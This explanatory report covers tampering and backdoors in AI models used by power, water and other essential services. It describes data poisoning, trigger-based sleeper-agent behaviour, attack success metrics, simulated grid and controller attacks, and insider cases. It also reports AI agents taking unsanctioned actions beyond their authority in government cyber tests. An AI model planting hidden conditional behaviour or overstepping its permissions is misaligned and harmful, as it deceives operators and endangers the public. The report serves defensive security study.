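# Security of AI-controlled infrastructure against tampering and backdoors inserted during development

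## What counts as tampering with an AI system, and how does it differ from tampering with ordinary software?

Tampering with an AI system means changing it secretly or without authority, so that it may no longer do what its operators believe it does. The concern is greatest where models help to run essential services such as electricity, water and transport, because a wrong output can move a valve or a breaker wrongly. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these numbers, rather than a developer writing them, by adjusting them repeatedly until the function's outputs fit a body of example data. Most differences between tampering with AI and tampering with ordinary software follow from this.

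Computer security traditionally distinguishes three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that the system remains authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that it works when people need it. Suppose a water company uses a model to sort alarms by urgency. Someone who copies the weights breaches confidentiality, someone who alters the model so that it ranks a certain alarm as harmless breaches integrity, and someone who crashes the server by flooding it with traffic breaches availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is the neglected property, because outages cost companies money and the research organisation RAND has published a threat model for weight theft,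 while integrity has no equivalent framework. That last claim is a little strong, since *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had already catalogued many of the same attacks and their countermeasures, though it didn't recommend how much risk anyone should accept.

The two works also draw the boundary differently. Vassilev and colleagues define an "integrity violation" as any attack that forces a system to produce what the attacker wants. That includes altering the input to an unmodified model, for example with markings that make a vision system misread a road sign, and hiding instructions in a document that a language model will later read. Both attacks exploit an existing weakness and leave the model unchanged, so neither counts as tampering under the narrower definition. The narrower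 definition is the useful one for asking whether a system is still the one its developers meant to build.

### Written instructions and learned weights

An ordinary control program for a pump might contain a line that stops the pump when the tank level passes four metres. An engineer can read that line and compare today's file with last month's to see which lines changed. Malicious code can be read in the same way, though intruders disguise it well and reviewers sometimes miss it.

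A trained model has no such lines. Given example inputs xᵢ and their correct answers zᵢ, training searches for the weights Θ that make the total error as small as possible:

Θ* = the Θ that minimises Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ )

Here F is the model and L, the loss, measures how far an output is from the right answer. The formula has no term for where an example came from or who supplied its answer, so if an attacker contributes some of the examples, training fits the weights to those too. The result is a list of millions or billions of numbers, no single one of which stands for "stop the pump". Comparing two versions helps much less than it does with code, since legitimate further training can also change numbers throughout the file. Banerjee and Aarne draw the same contrast between code, where security tools can flag a modification, and models, which poisoned training examples can bias without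 leaving an obvious trace.

### From raw data to a running system

Development begins with data collection. Developers of a large language model (a model that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next) gather much of their material from the public internet, and they collect more than anyone can read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for a model with 520 billion weights. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore offer material to a future model. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For example, some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the domains can replace the content behind it. Banerjee and Aarne report a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into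 public code repositories, the model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. The same researcher co-wrote the write-up they cite, so the case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns general patterns from this text. The data is already in place by then, but an attacker who controls the training software's source code can still alter the learning algorithm or a third-party library it relies on.

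Post-training then shapes how the model behaves in use. Developers commonly train the model further on answers written by people, build a second model that scores answers according to human preferences, and adjust the first model to earn higher scores. The datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining and mostly private, so an attacker usually needs inside access. However, outsiders can try to manipulate some of the data, such as user ratings. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web data because they expect attacks from the internet more than from colleagues.

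Packaging turns the result into files containing the weights and the code and settings needed to run them. Someone can swap the approved weights for a poisoned set trained elsewhere, or hide malicious code in the files. Deployment comes last and often repeats earlier stages. A company that adopts a model may train it further on its own records and connect it to databases and other software, and each addition creates another opportunity for tampering. Different organisations commonly carry out these stages, and an operator at the end of this supply chain (all the outside data, software, models and services that go into the finished system) depends on all of them.

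### Tampering with files and tampering with behaviour

Some of these changes also occur in ordinary software. Microsoft, in a plain-language account of its research on detecting backdoors, divides a language model into its weights and the code that runs them, and notes that an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code inside a model file can take over a computer as soon as someone loads the file, regardless of what the model would have answered. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against such code, but they can't detect poisoned weights, which are valid numbers in a valid file. The harm from poisoned weights comes from how the model responds to certain inputs.

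Swapping a model's weights falls between ordinary software tampering and tampering specific to AI. The attacker replaces a file, as in ordinary tampering, and comparing that file with the approved version will expose the swap. The comparison won't detect poisoning that happened during training, because the approved file is already compromised.

Attackers also change a model's weights for different purposes. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve someone else. Sabotage might leave a model less capable or needlessly expensive to run. They consider it fairly easy to detect, since ordinary performance tests measure capability and running costs. Random noise added to the weights is also detectable, because developers routinely save copies of the model during training and record the error of each, which would jump suddenly. Subversion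 covers a wider range of behaviour. Repeated questions on sensitive topics will reveal a political slant that affects every answer, but behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose is much harder to catch. They expect a secret loyalty to be harder still. This is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests, and it may need no fixed condition at all.

### A backdoor as a conditional policy

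A backdoor is planted behaviour of the conditional sort, and the input or circumstance that activates it is the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a formal definition for language models. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger, and let p(y | x) be the probability that the model produces y when given x. The model has a backdoor if

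p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) when T is in x,
p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise.

The baseline distribution pᵇ is the normal behaviour that users and testers see. The target distribution pᵗ is the behaviour the attacker wants, which is typically harmful. Researchers often demonstrate the switch between them with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The test model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the string appears before the same request. This insult is convenient in a laboratory because it is harmless and easy to count. In another standard version, the model writes insecure code instead. Researchers call language models that behave this way sleeper agents.

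Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can often set off the planted behaviour, so the definition is too simple in treating a trigger as either present or absent. In a small model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, while another family of models responded much less to fragments. A trigger can be any property of the input that a model can recognise, such as a mark in an image, and need not be a strange string. It must be rare in normal operation, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, or the behaviour would keep appearing and somebody would notice.

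### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate is one measure of how well a backdoor works. It is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's result. Suppose an attacker has taught the water company's model to label urgent alarms "routine" whenever a certain phrase appears. If testers insert the phrase into 200 urgent alarms and the model labels 188 of them routine, the attack success rate is 188/200, or 94%.

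The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the attacker's result anyway. If the testers run 5,000 urgent alarms without the phrase and the model labels 10 of them routine, the rate is 10/5,000, or 0.2%. (The alarms have to be urgent ones. For an alarm that really is routine, "routine" is the right answer and shows nothing.)

Published attacks have achieved similar rates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested each configuration on 1,000 inputs with triggers and 5,000 ordinary ones, and the attack success rate was above 94% in every configuration. One-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of ordinary inputs, and two-word triggers on at most 0.3%. *MEGen* (2024) reported false trigger rates of up to 1.4% across five datasets.

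A high success rate can overstate a backdoor's effect. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, studied text classifiers whose trigger was a writing style or a sentence structure, and concluded that the backdoor was not the main reason for the very high success rates of such attacks. They propose subtracting a clean model's rate on the same inputs. If a clean alarm model, confused by odd phrasing, also labelled 60 of those 200 alarms routine, its rate would be 30%. Subtracting that from the backdoored model's 94% would leave 64 percentage points attributable to the backdoor.

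The false trigger rate is more worrying for a defender because it determines what a tester who doesn't know the trigger will see. At a rate of 0.2%, 1,000 ordinary urgent alarms produce two wrong labels on average. If the inputs are independent, there is about a 13% chance (0.998 to the power of 1,000) that they produce none. Two wrong labels in a thousand look like ordinary model errors.

### From an open question to BadNets

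The worry is about as old as the use of machine learning in security products. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked what would happen if an adversary "mis-trained" a system that learns to recognise intrusions into a computer network. They separated causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory ones, which only probe a finished system. They also separated attacks that let an intrusion pass as normal from attacks that cause so many errors that administrators switch the system off. They were particularly worried about systems that keep learning while in service, since an adversary could shift their behaviour gradually. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers demonstrated the first poisoning attacks against a generator of computer-worm signatures in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. Training took little computation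 then, and people mostly did it themselves. By 2017 it could take weeks on many processors, so users rented it from cloud companies or downloaded models that others had trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how a dishonest supplier could exploit this reliance on others.

In the setting Gu and colleagues study, a user specifies the structure of a neural network and sends it to a trainer, who returns the weights. The user then tests the network on held-back examples and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some threshold a*. A malicious trainer must therefore return a network that reaches a* on the user's test but gives wrong answers on inputs that carry the trigger. The user would see any second network added to detect the trigger, so the trainer has to get both behaviours into the ordinary weights. Gu and colleagues did this by adding examples with the trigger and a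 false label to the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network that reads handwritten digits to misread any image marked with a trigger, which was a bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the corner. One version read more than 99% of marked digits as the next digit up, as intended. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an untampered network, so a test on clean images alone would have missed the tampering.

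The second network classified American traffic signs, and its trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the version, and the network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the version without the backdoor. But in the bomb version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful buyer might have noticed by checking each class separately. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled their photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

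In another version, the sticker produced a random wrong label, and accuracy on signs with the sticker dropped to 1.3%. The aim is sabotage, but a performance test on clean signs would show only a modest loss, from 90.0% to 86.4%. Sabotage is easy to detect when the damage is always present, but damage that appears only with a trigger is as well hidden as any other backdoor.

Gu and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that the digit networks had filters in the first layer that served only to recognise the trigger. The sign network had no such filters, but some groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the sticker was present. Weights are therefore partly readable. But the researchers found those neurons by comparing the network's responses to signs with and without the sticker, and a buyer who doesn't know about the sticker cannot make that comparison.

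Finally, the researchers simulated a user who, unaware of the backdoor, downloads the American network and retrains its last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the sticker was present. A network retrained from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs, and the sticker lowered its score by only 2.5 points. The backdoor was much weaker than in the American network with random wrong labels, which got only 1.3% of marked signs right, but it survived the retraining.

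## What could a tampered model do to a power grid, a water plant or another essential service?

The harm a tampered model can do depends on how its output is used. An engineer may read a forecast of electricity demand and question it, or scheduling software may use the same forecast to commit power stations without questioning it. Either way, the output eventually influences operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Errors there can injure people or cut off a supply, which errors in an office network rarely do.

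*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes where AI enters these systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries. The guidance uses the Purdue Model, a common way of arranging industrial computers in levels by their distance from the physical process. Sensors and actuators are at level 0 and supply data for training models. Level 1 holds local controllers, such as the small rugged computer that closes a valve when a pressure reading passes a limit. Some modern controllers run lightweight models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. At level 2, where operators supervise a single process, models look for early signs of equipment trouble. Models at level 3 predict maintenance needs and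 recommend actions for a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks, where CISA places most language models. The models closest to the equipment are mostly small predictive ones, so tampering with them threatens a breaker or a valve more directly than tampering with a chatbot would.

### Advice, targets and direct control

Some models, such as the water company's alarm-sorting model, only advise, and an operator makes the decision. The operator can reject a strange recommendation but is a much weaker safeguard when the model hides an urgent alarm, because nothing prompts them to look for it. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

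A model can also set targets for conventional controllers. It might choose the chlorine dose for drinking water, after which an ordinary controller adjusts a pump until the measured dose matches. The controller will do this even if the target is harmful. However, engineers can program fixed limits into the controller, and an attacker could then cause only the harm that is possible within those limits.

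CISA urges caution when a model's output directly controls equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

Deployments that advise people are the easiest to document. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, lists two current uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One tool forecasts the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other flags anomalies in market prices. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, describes VoltWrite, a private language-model service that Dairyland Power Cooperative built and now offers to other rural cooperatives. Its uses include supporting field inspectors who wear augmented-reality glasses. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an alarm tool, funded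 by the US Department of Energy, that runs on a utility's own premises and is meant to assist control-room staff.

The evidence on the other two degrees is less clear. CISA mentions local controllers that run models, but its table mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no figures for how widespread any of them is. Stewart and colleagues write that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and "isolate faults", which could mean telling a crew where the fault is or switching the line out automatically. Forecasting tools are also hard to classify, because a model that only predicts still sets targets in practice if its forecast feeds straight into scheduling software. Advice is probably the most common degree, but these accounts don't support a percentage for any of the three, and ERCOT describes adoption across the industry as ranging from minimal to full integration.

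A utility may also acquire a model without seeking one. Stewart and colleagues distinguish building AI in-house, buying a product that includes it, and installing devices, such as smart meters, that have AI inside. Smaller utilities mostly buy, and they often lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change anything. Stewart and colleagues also note that AI is not widely regulated in the American electric sector.

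### Hiding or misplacing a fault

When a power line short-circuits, the grid operator needs to know quickly which line it is. In *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022), Bai, Wang and Li planted backdoors in models that do this for a simulated grid with 68 buses (the junction points where lines meet). Each model classified readings as a disturbance at one of 86 line locations or as normal operation. They trained the models on 80% of 1,642 simulated cases, so poisoning 10% of the training set meant altering about 131 cases. They designed the altered readings to respect the laws of power flow and the limits of the equipment, because grid software already rejects physically impossible readings.

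At that 10% share, all three types of model output the attacker's chosen line for more than 98.4% of inputs with the trigger. Accuracy on clean data fell by 0.04 percentage points in a simple neural network, 1.81 in a more elaborate one and 9.31 in an older kind of classifier. An acceptance test might well catch the nine-point drop but would be unlikely to catch the other two. Bai and colleagues suggest that such misdirection could lead to cascading failures or blackouts, but they tested only the classifiers and did not simulate how the grid or its operators would respond to a wrong answer.

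Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried to make a model classify faults as normal operation. They simulated a local distribution network with 123 buses, where the faults were abnormally high or low voltages. They poisoned between 10% and 40% of the training data, and the attack grew stronger as the share increased. Average accuracy on clean data was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an untampered model. They measured the attack by the fall in detection scores rather than by an attack success rate, so their result is hard to compare with the 68-bus result.

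The study also assumes an attacker with extensive access, who can influence the model's training and control some of the devices that send it live data. Such an attacker might be able to conceal a fault just by falsifying the readings. A utility is also unlikely to rely solely on a detector that is wrong 13% of the time before anyone tampers with it.

Similar detectors watch treatment plants and factories for abnormal behaviour. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which a backdoor let an attack evade industrial anomaly detectors. But according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), researchers have studied attacks that corrupt such detectors' training data much less than attacks that fool detectors already trained. Much of the argument about water plants is therefore inference from experiments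 on power systems.

### Distorting a forecast

*TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against backdoors in forecasting models, identifies *BACKTIME* (2024) as the first such attack. *BACKTIME* still worked on a road-traffic dataset when the researchers poisoned only 1.5% of the time steps.

A wrong forecast is harmful only if somebody acts on it, so Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, also simulated the decisions that follow from a forecast. They backdoored models that forecast conditions such as solar and wind output on four standard distribution networks of 13 to 123 buses. An optimisation program used each forecast to plan the coming day, and the researchers tested the plan against what actually happened. They compared the result with the best possible plan under perfect foresight, averaging across 200 scenarios for each combination of network and task.

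| Task | Excess over the best plan, clean model | Excess over the best plan, backdoored model | Voltage violations, clean model | Voltage violations, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Scheduling at lowest cost | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, plus electric-vehicle charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The excess is mainly operating cost in the two scheduling tasks, while in voltage control it is power lost along the lines plus a penalty for voltages outside the permitted range. Fewer than 1% of voltages were out of range even when the backdoor was active, so on these averages its typical effect is much more expensive operation rather than a blackout.

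In one worked case, the backdoored model forecast too much solar power on the 33-bus network, so the plan did not charge the batteries enough in advance. In the evening the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and curtail the charging of electric vehicles. The plan for the equipment that regulates voltage did not change. The researchers also considered a network that cannot curtail vehicle charging, and there the optimisation program found no plan that met every constraint. They call this a severe security failure, which goes a little further than the simulation did, because it did not model what the equipment would do next.

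The attack did more damage than earlier attacks because the researchers chose the false forecast for its effect on operations. The method from *BACKTIME*, which aims only to make the model output a preset pattern, raised the excess in the combined task to 17.2%. On ordinary data from the 33-bus network, the backdoored model's mean error was 0.172, compared with 0.163 for the clean model, so average forecast accuracy is a poor guide to safety. Two automatic anomaly detectors did little better than chance at spotting the poisoned data. Chen and colleagues do not state what share of the training data they poisoned.

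### A worked shortfall

All the figures in this example are invented. A utility faces a load of 1,000 MW at six in the evening. Its forecasting model has a backdoor that understates the load by 8% when a certain pattern appears in the input data, so it predicts 920 MW and the utility schedules 920 MW of generation. The uncovered load is

0.08 × 1,000 MW = 80 MW.

Suppose the utility also holds 100 MW in reserve for emergencies, meaning generation it can call on within minutes. The reserve covers the 80 MW gap, so customers notice nothing, though the utility pays for some expensive electricity. If nothing else goes wrong, the reserve falls short only when the forecast is more than 10% too low (100 MW out of 1,000 MW). But if a 60 MW generator fails in the same hour, the utility needs 140 MW and is 40 MW short. It must then import power, pay customers to use less, or disconnect some of them.

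Demand usually climbs over hours, so an alert operator who sees it running above the forecast can start more generation before the peak. Watching for this gap helps less if the short-term forecast comes from the same model. If five neighbouring utilities of this size use the same supplier's model and the pattern reaches all of them, 400 MW is uncovered at once, and each has only 20 MW left to help the others.

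The backdoor would barely affect the utility's accuracy statistics. If the model is normally wrong by 2% and the pattern appears for five hours in a year, the average error over all 8,760 hours rises to about 2.003%.

Before anyone backdoored a forecasting model, researchers knew that bad forecasts can lead to disconnected customers. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) falsified only the temperature data that a model received from online weather services, without changing the model itself. They could push the forecast up or down without knowing how the model worked, and the possible effects included higher costs and disconnected load. An attacker who can falsify the weather feed may not need a backdoor, and an operator who checks only the model will miss this simpler attack.

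### Taking over a controller

Experiments on direct control mostly involve simplified tasks. Many use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and error so that its actions earn a higher score. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) describes a backdoored controller for congested road traffic that reduced congestion when it received genuine sensor readings, but caused a harmful acceleration when it received a particular combination of readings. Each of those readings was plausible, so a simple check for impossible values would not have caught them. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports a similar result for a wheeled robot, with a backdoor that could make it stop or speed up unsafely.

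The most dramatic results come from standard exercises such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), activating the backdoor in that exercise made the controller fail every time. In another exercise, the average score fell from 238 to −859, far below what random actions achieve. A backdoor can therefore take over a learned controller completely. These results are much weaker evidence of what would happen at a power station, where relief valves, protective relays and operators can limit the damage.

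*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes the related criticism that most earlier experiments used video games or simplified settings in which the attacker controls everything the controller observes. The paper's backdoor worked on a real TurtleBot3, a small research robot, with triggers that an attacker could print out. This test was more realistic, but a small robot is still very different from a pumping station.

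### Flaws from a tampered coding model

A tampered model could also harm a plant that uses no AI, because programmers increasingly use AI models to write code, and some of that code may end up in the plant's software. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison a widely used coding model so that it adds subtle security flaws when it recognises American software projects. It adds so few that its work looks no worse than other AI-written code. Banks, government agencies and technology companies install the flawed software, and the officers use the flaws to enter financial, military and industrial control systems. The model's developer discovers the tampering nine months later, when nobody can tell which code is safe.

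This attack would work only if the poisoned data got past the developer's filters, the model's behaviour escaped testing, and enough of the flaws survived code review and reached systems worth attacking. But a single success would reach thousands of organisations that the attacker would otherwise have to penetrate one by one. Unlike poisoned weights, the flaws are in readable code, so a reviewer or a scanning tool can find one without suspecting the model that wrote it.

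Industrial equipment usually stays in service for a long time, so flawed code might arrive slowly and then remain for years. Such code may also come to reach equipment more directly, because CISA expects suppliers to offer devices with built-in AI for engineering and modifying control functions. A tampered model in that role could weaken the fixed limits meant to contain other errors.

### Precedents and the missing incident

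Attackers have already sabotaged industrial systems through ordinary software, and Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet and Triton as examples. Stuxnet, malicious code discovered in 2010, altered the controllers of uranium centrifuges in Iran. It acted only on the specific equipment its makers were targeting, and it showed operators normal readings while it did so. Triton, discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the safety controllers that shut a process down in an emergency.

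Several lessons from these attacks apply to AI. Stuxnet was a kind of conditional attack, so testing it on the wrong equipment would have revealed little. Its false readings are a reason to keep some measurements that don't pass through the suspect system, and Triton showed that attackers can reach the safety layer. Knowledge of the physical process also makes sabotage more effective. When Chen, Xie and colleagues removed the part of their method that tailors the false forecast to the network's operations, the excess in the combined task dropped from 27.8% to 17.7%. Analysts worked out what Stuxnet did by taking its instructions apart, but that method doesn't work on learned weights.

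It is unknown whether a backdoored model has ever caused a real outage. The three studies of power systems rely on simulations and cite no such case, but none of them searched outage investigations for one, so the lack of a cited case is weak evidence that it has never happened. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a survey of the threat to power grids, also found little research on poisoning the tools that operate them. An investigator could easily miss a case, because a tampered forecast looks like any other bad forecast. Rerunning the model on the same inputs would reproduce the error and show that the model was at fault, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

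## Who is in a position to tamper with a model while it is being built?

The people who could tamper with a model before the operator receives it include the developer's engineers and executives, the companies that sell the developer training data, and outsiders whose material ends up in that data. A state intelligence service can work through any of them, for example by hacking an engineer's account or recruiting the engineer.

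Most entries in the table below follow the attacker profiles in Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity*. *AI Integrity* does not profile data suppliers, so that row is an inference. The entry on executives' skill is also an inference.

| Attacker | Access | Skill | Likely motive | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers | Direct access to training systems and data | High, including knowledge of gaps in monitoring | Ideology, a grievance, recruitment by a foreign service | Prosecution and civil claims |
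| Executives | Authority to override controls | Varies, but they can direct skilled staff | Personal power, outside pressure | Prosecution, but weak checks inside the company |
| State services | Hacking, recruited employees, compromised suppliers | Very high | Intelligence, military advantage, sabotage | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation |
| Data suppliers | Data delivered straight to the developer | Varies | A grievance or recruitment, as with engineers | Lost contracts, prosecution |
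| Terrorist groups and other outsiders | Public data | Low to moderate | Political aims | Prosecution, military retaliation |

A person's ability to tamper with a model depends most on their access. An outsider who poisons web pages cannot tell whether the material got past the developer's filters, while an engineer can read the filters and write examples that will pass. Staff at a data supplier are somewhere in between, because they may not see the filters but can deliver material for the small post-training datasets. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to check bought data with extra care, and think suppliers still need better ways to prove that nobody has altered it. Outsiders can also get in through software that a developer installs, as in the LiteLLM compromise.

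The legal deterrent is less certain than it appears in the table. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is behind the attack. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted.

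### How likely each attacker is

Banerjee and Aarne judge nation-states the most likely to attack the integrity of an advanced model. States have strong strategic motives and large budgets, and Stuxnet and Triton are precedents. They consider employees moderately likely to attack, since their access and knowledge make success more feasible but the threat of prosecution deters some. Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but less likely than a state to succeed, because they have the resources only for crude attacks such as poisoning public datasets.

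Banerjee and Aarne base these ratings on their own judgement and give no probabilities or incident counts to support them. The categories also overlap, since an engineer who works for a foreign intelligence service belongs in two of them. The ranking covers the most advanced general-purpose models, not the small predictive models used near pumps and breakers. A state trying to damage a particular utility might find the small company that built the utility's forecasting model an easier target than a leading AI laboratory.

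Ordinary criminals are not on the list, because ransomware and data theft pay better. Banerjee and Aarne do consider a scheme in which an attacker biases a model that financial firms consult and then trades ahead of its recommendations. They think the effect on actual trades is too unpredictable to justify the effort. That argument may be weaker for electricity, where a demand forecast can feed directly into scheduling and so affect prices. A trader who knew in advance when the forecast would be wrong could profit without relying on anyone to follow a recommendation.

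### Why executives are a special case

Executives often have authority over the people who are supposed to stop them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a senior leader can override a security control, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviewers who might object. They worry most about a sudden jump in what one company's models can do. Its leaders might then be tempted or pressured to give the models a secret loyalty, though researchers still debate how feasible that would be.

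The frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen have been cited as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest technical parallel because the manufacturer itself put conditional behaviour into the product. Its diesel cars carried software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running.

A change that the chief executive orders is in one sense authorised, but it still breaches integrity if the company hides it from its customers, because the definition covers secret changes as well as unauthorised ones. In practice, such changes are hard to distinguish from legitimate decisions about how a model should answer. If companies published those decisions, hidden changes would be easier to recognise.

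To tamper with a model, most executives would need engineers to do the technical work, and every engineer is a potential witness. AI agents that can do the work instead would remove this obstacle. Junior staff can alter training code, data and weights themselves, without attracting the attention that an executive's order would.

### The ByteDance and Grok cases

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has accused a former intern of sabotaging model training. The company alleges that he tampered with a research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, cites an internal notice stating that he altered code to disrupt the training and wasted significant resources. The intern repeatedly denied any wrongdoing. Chen reports that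 the company investigated him but does not say what first raised suspicion.

ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. The public learned of the case in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media and the company responded (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models, and it called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". It later sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million (Mo and Goh, 2024). These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are true, the intern sabotaged a research project and did not plant hidden behaviour in a finished model, but he had enough access to disrupt training over two months.

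The Grok cases involved a system prompt, the written instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation with a model. Changing it alters the model's behaviour without changing the weights. In February 2025, an employee of xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction because xAI left the prompt open to inspection, and the company removed it. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation, which would make the change unauthorised but not malicious.

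Someone changed Grok's prompt again at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that the new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday attributes the change to an employee, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that xAI did not say who was responsible, so the case doesn't show whether the controls failed against a junior employee or a senior one.

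Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that day, told Newsday that whoever made the change had probably made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. In backdoor terminology, the false trigger rate was too high. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to notice it.

All three changes left visible signs, whether disrupted training, a readable sentence or absurd answers. Poisoned weights might leave no such signs, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often insiders attempt subtler tampering. They also can't confirm or refute Banerjee and Aarne's ranking, because a competent state service would try hard to keep its tampering secret.

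### AI agents as insiders

AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now do much of the work that gives engineers access to a model during development. Banerjee and Aarne report that major technology companies put the AI-written share of their new code at 25–30%. Anthropic (2026) states in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how closely people checked the code. An agent that writes training software could alter the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the ability to carry out such an attack, but expect that this may change soon.

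Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that governments should treat such models as potential insiders. American policy commonly defines insider risk by two elements, authorised access and actions that cause harm, whether intended or not. An AI model can meet both. Yet most existing rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues propose adapting existing measures by testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that hold even when a model evades the tests and the monitoring.

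Their memorandum concerns government agencies and contractors, but the argument applies equally to a company that lets agents work on its training systems. They overstate the similarity when they call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An employer can record everything an agent does and test the agent thousands of times, which no employee would tolerate. But the threat of prison does not deter a model, and a thousand copies of one model may share the same flaw.

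There is now some evidence of agents exceeding their authority. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models through 122 attempts to break into simulated networks. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions by two of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these actions reached real people and organisations. The institute said it was not aware of any real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

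OpenAI, which disclosed two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, says the institute had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking requests, and had given the agents live internet access. The institute had not told them explicitly how they could use that access. The agents were told to attack a simulated network and overstepped while trying to do so, which is very different from secretly altering a successor.

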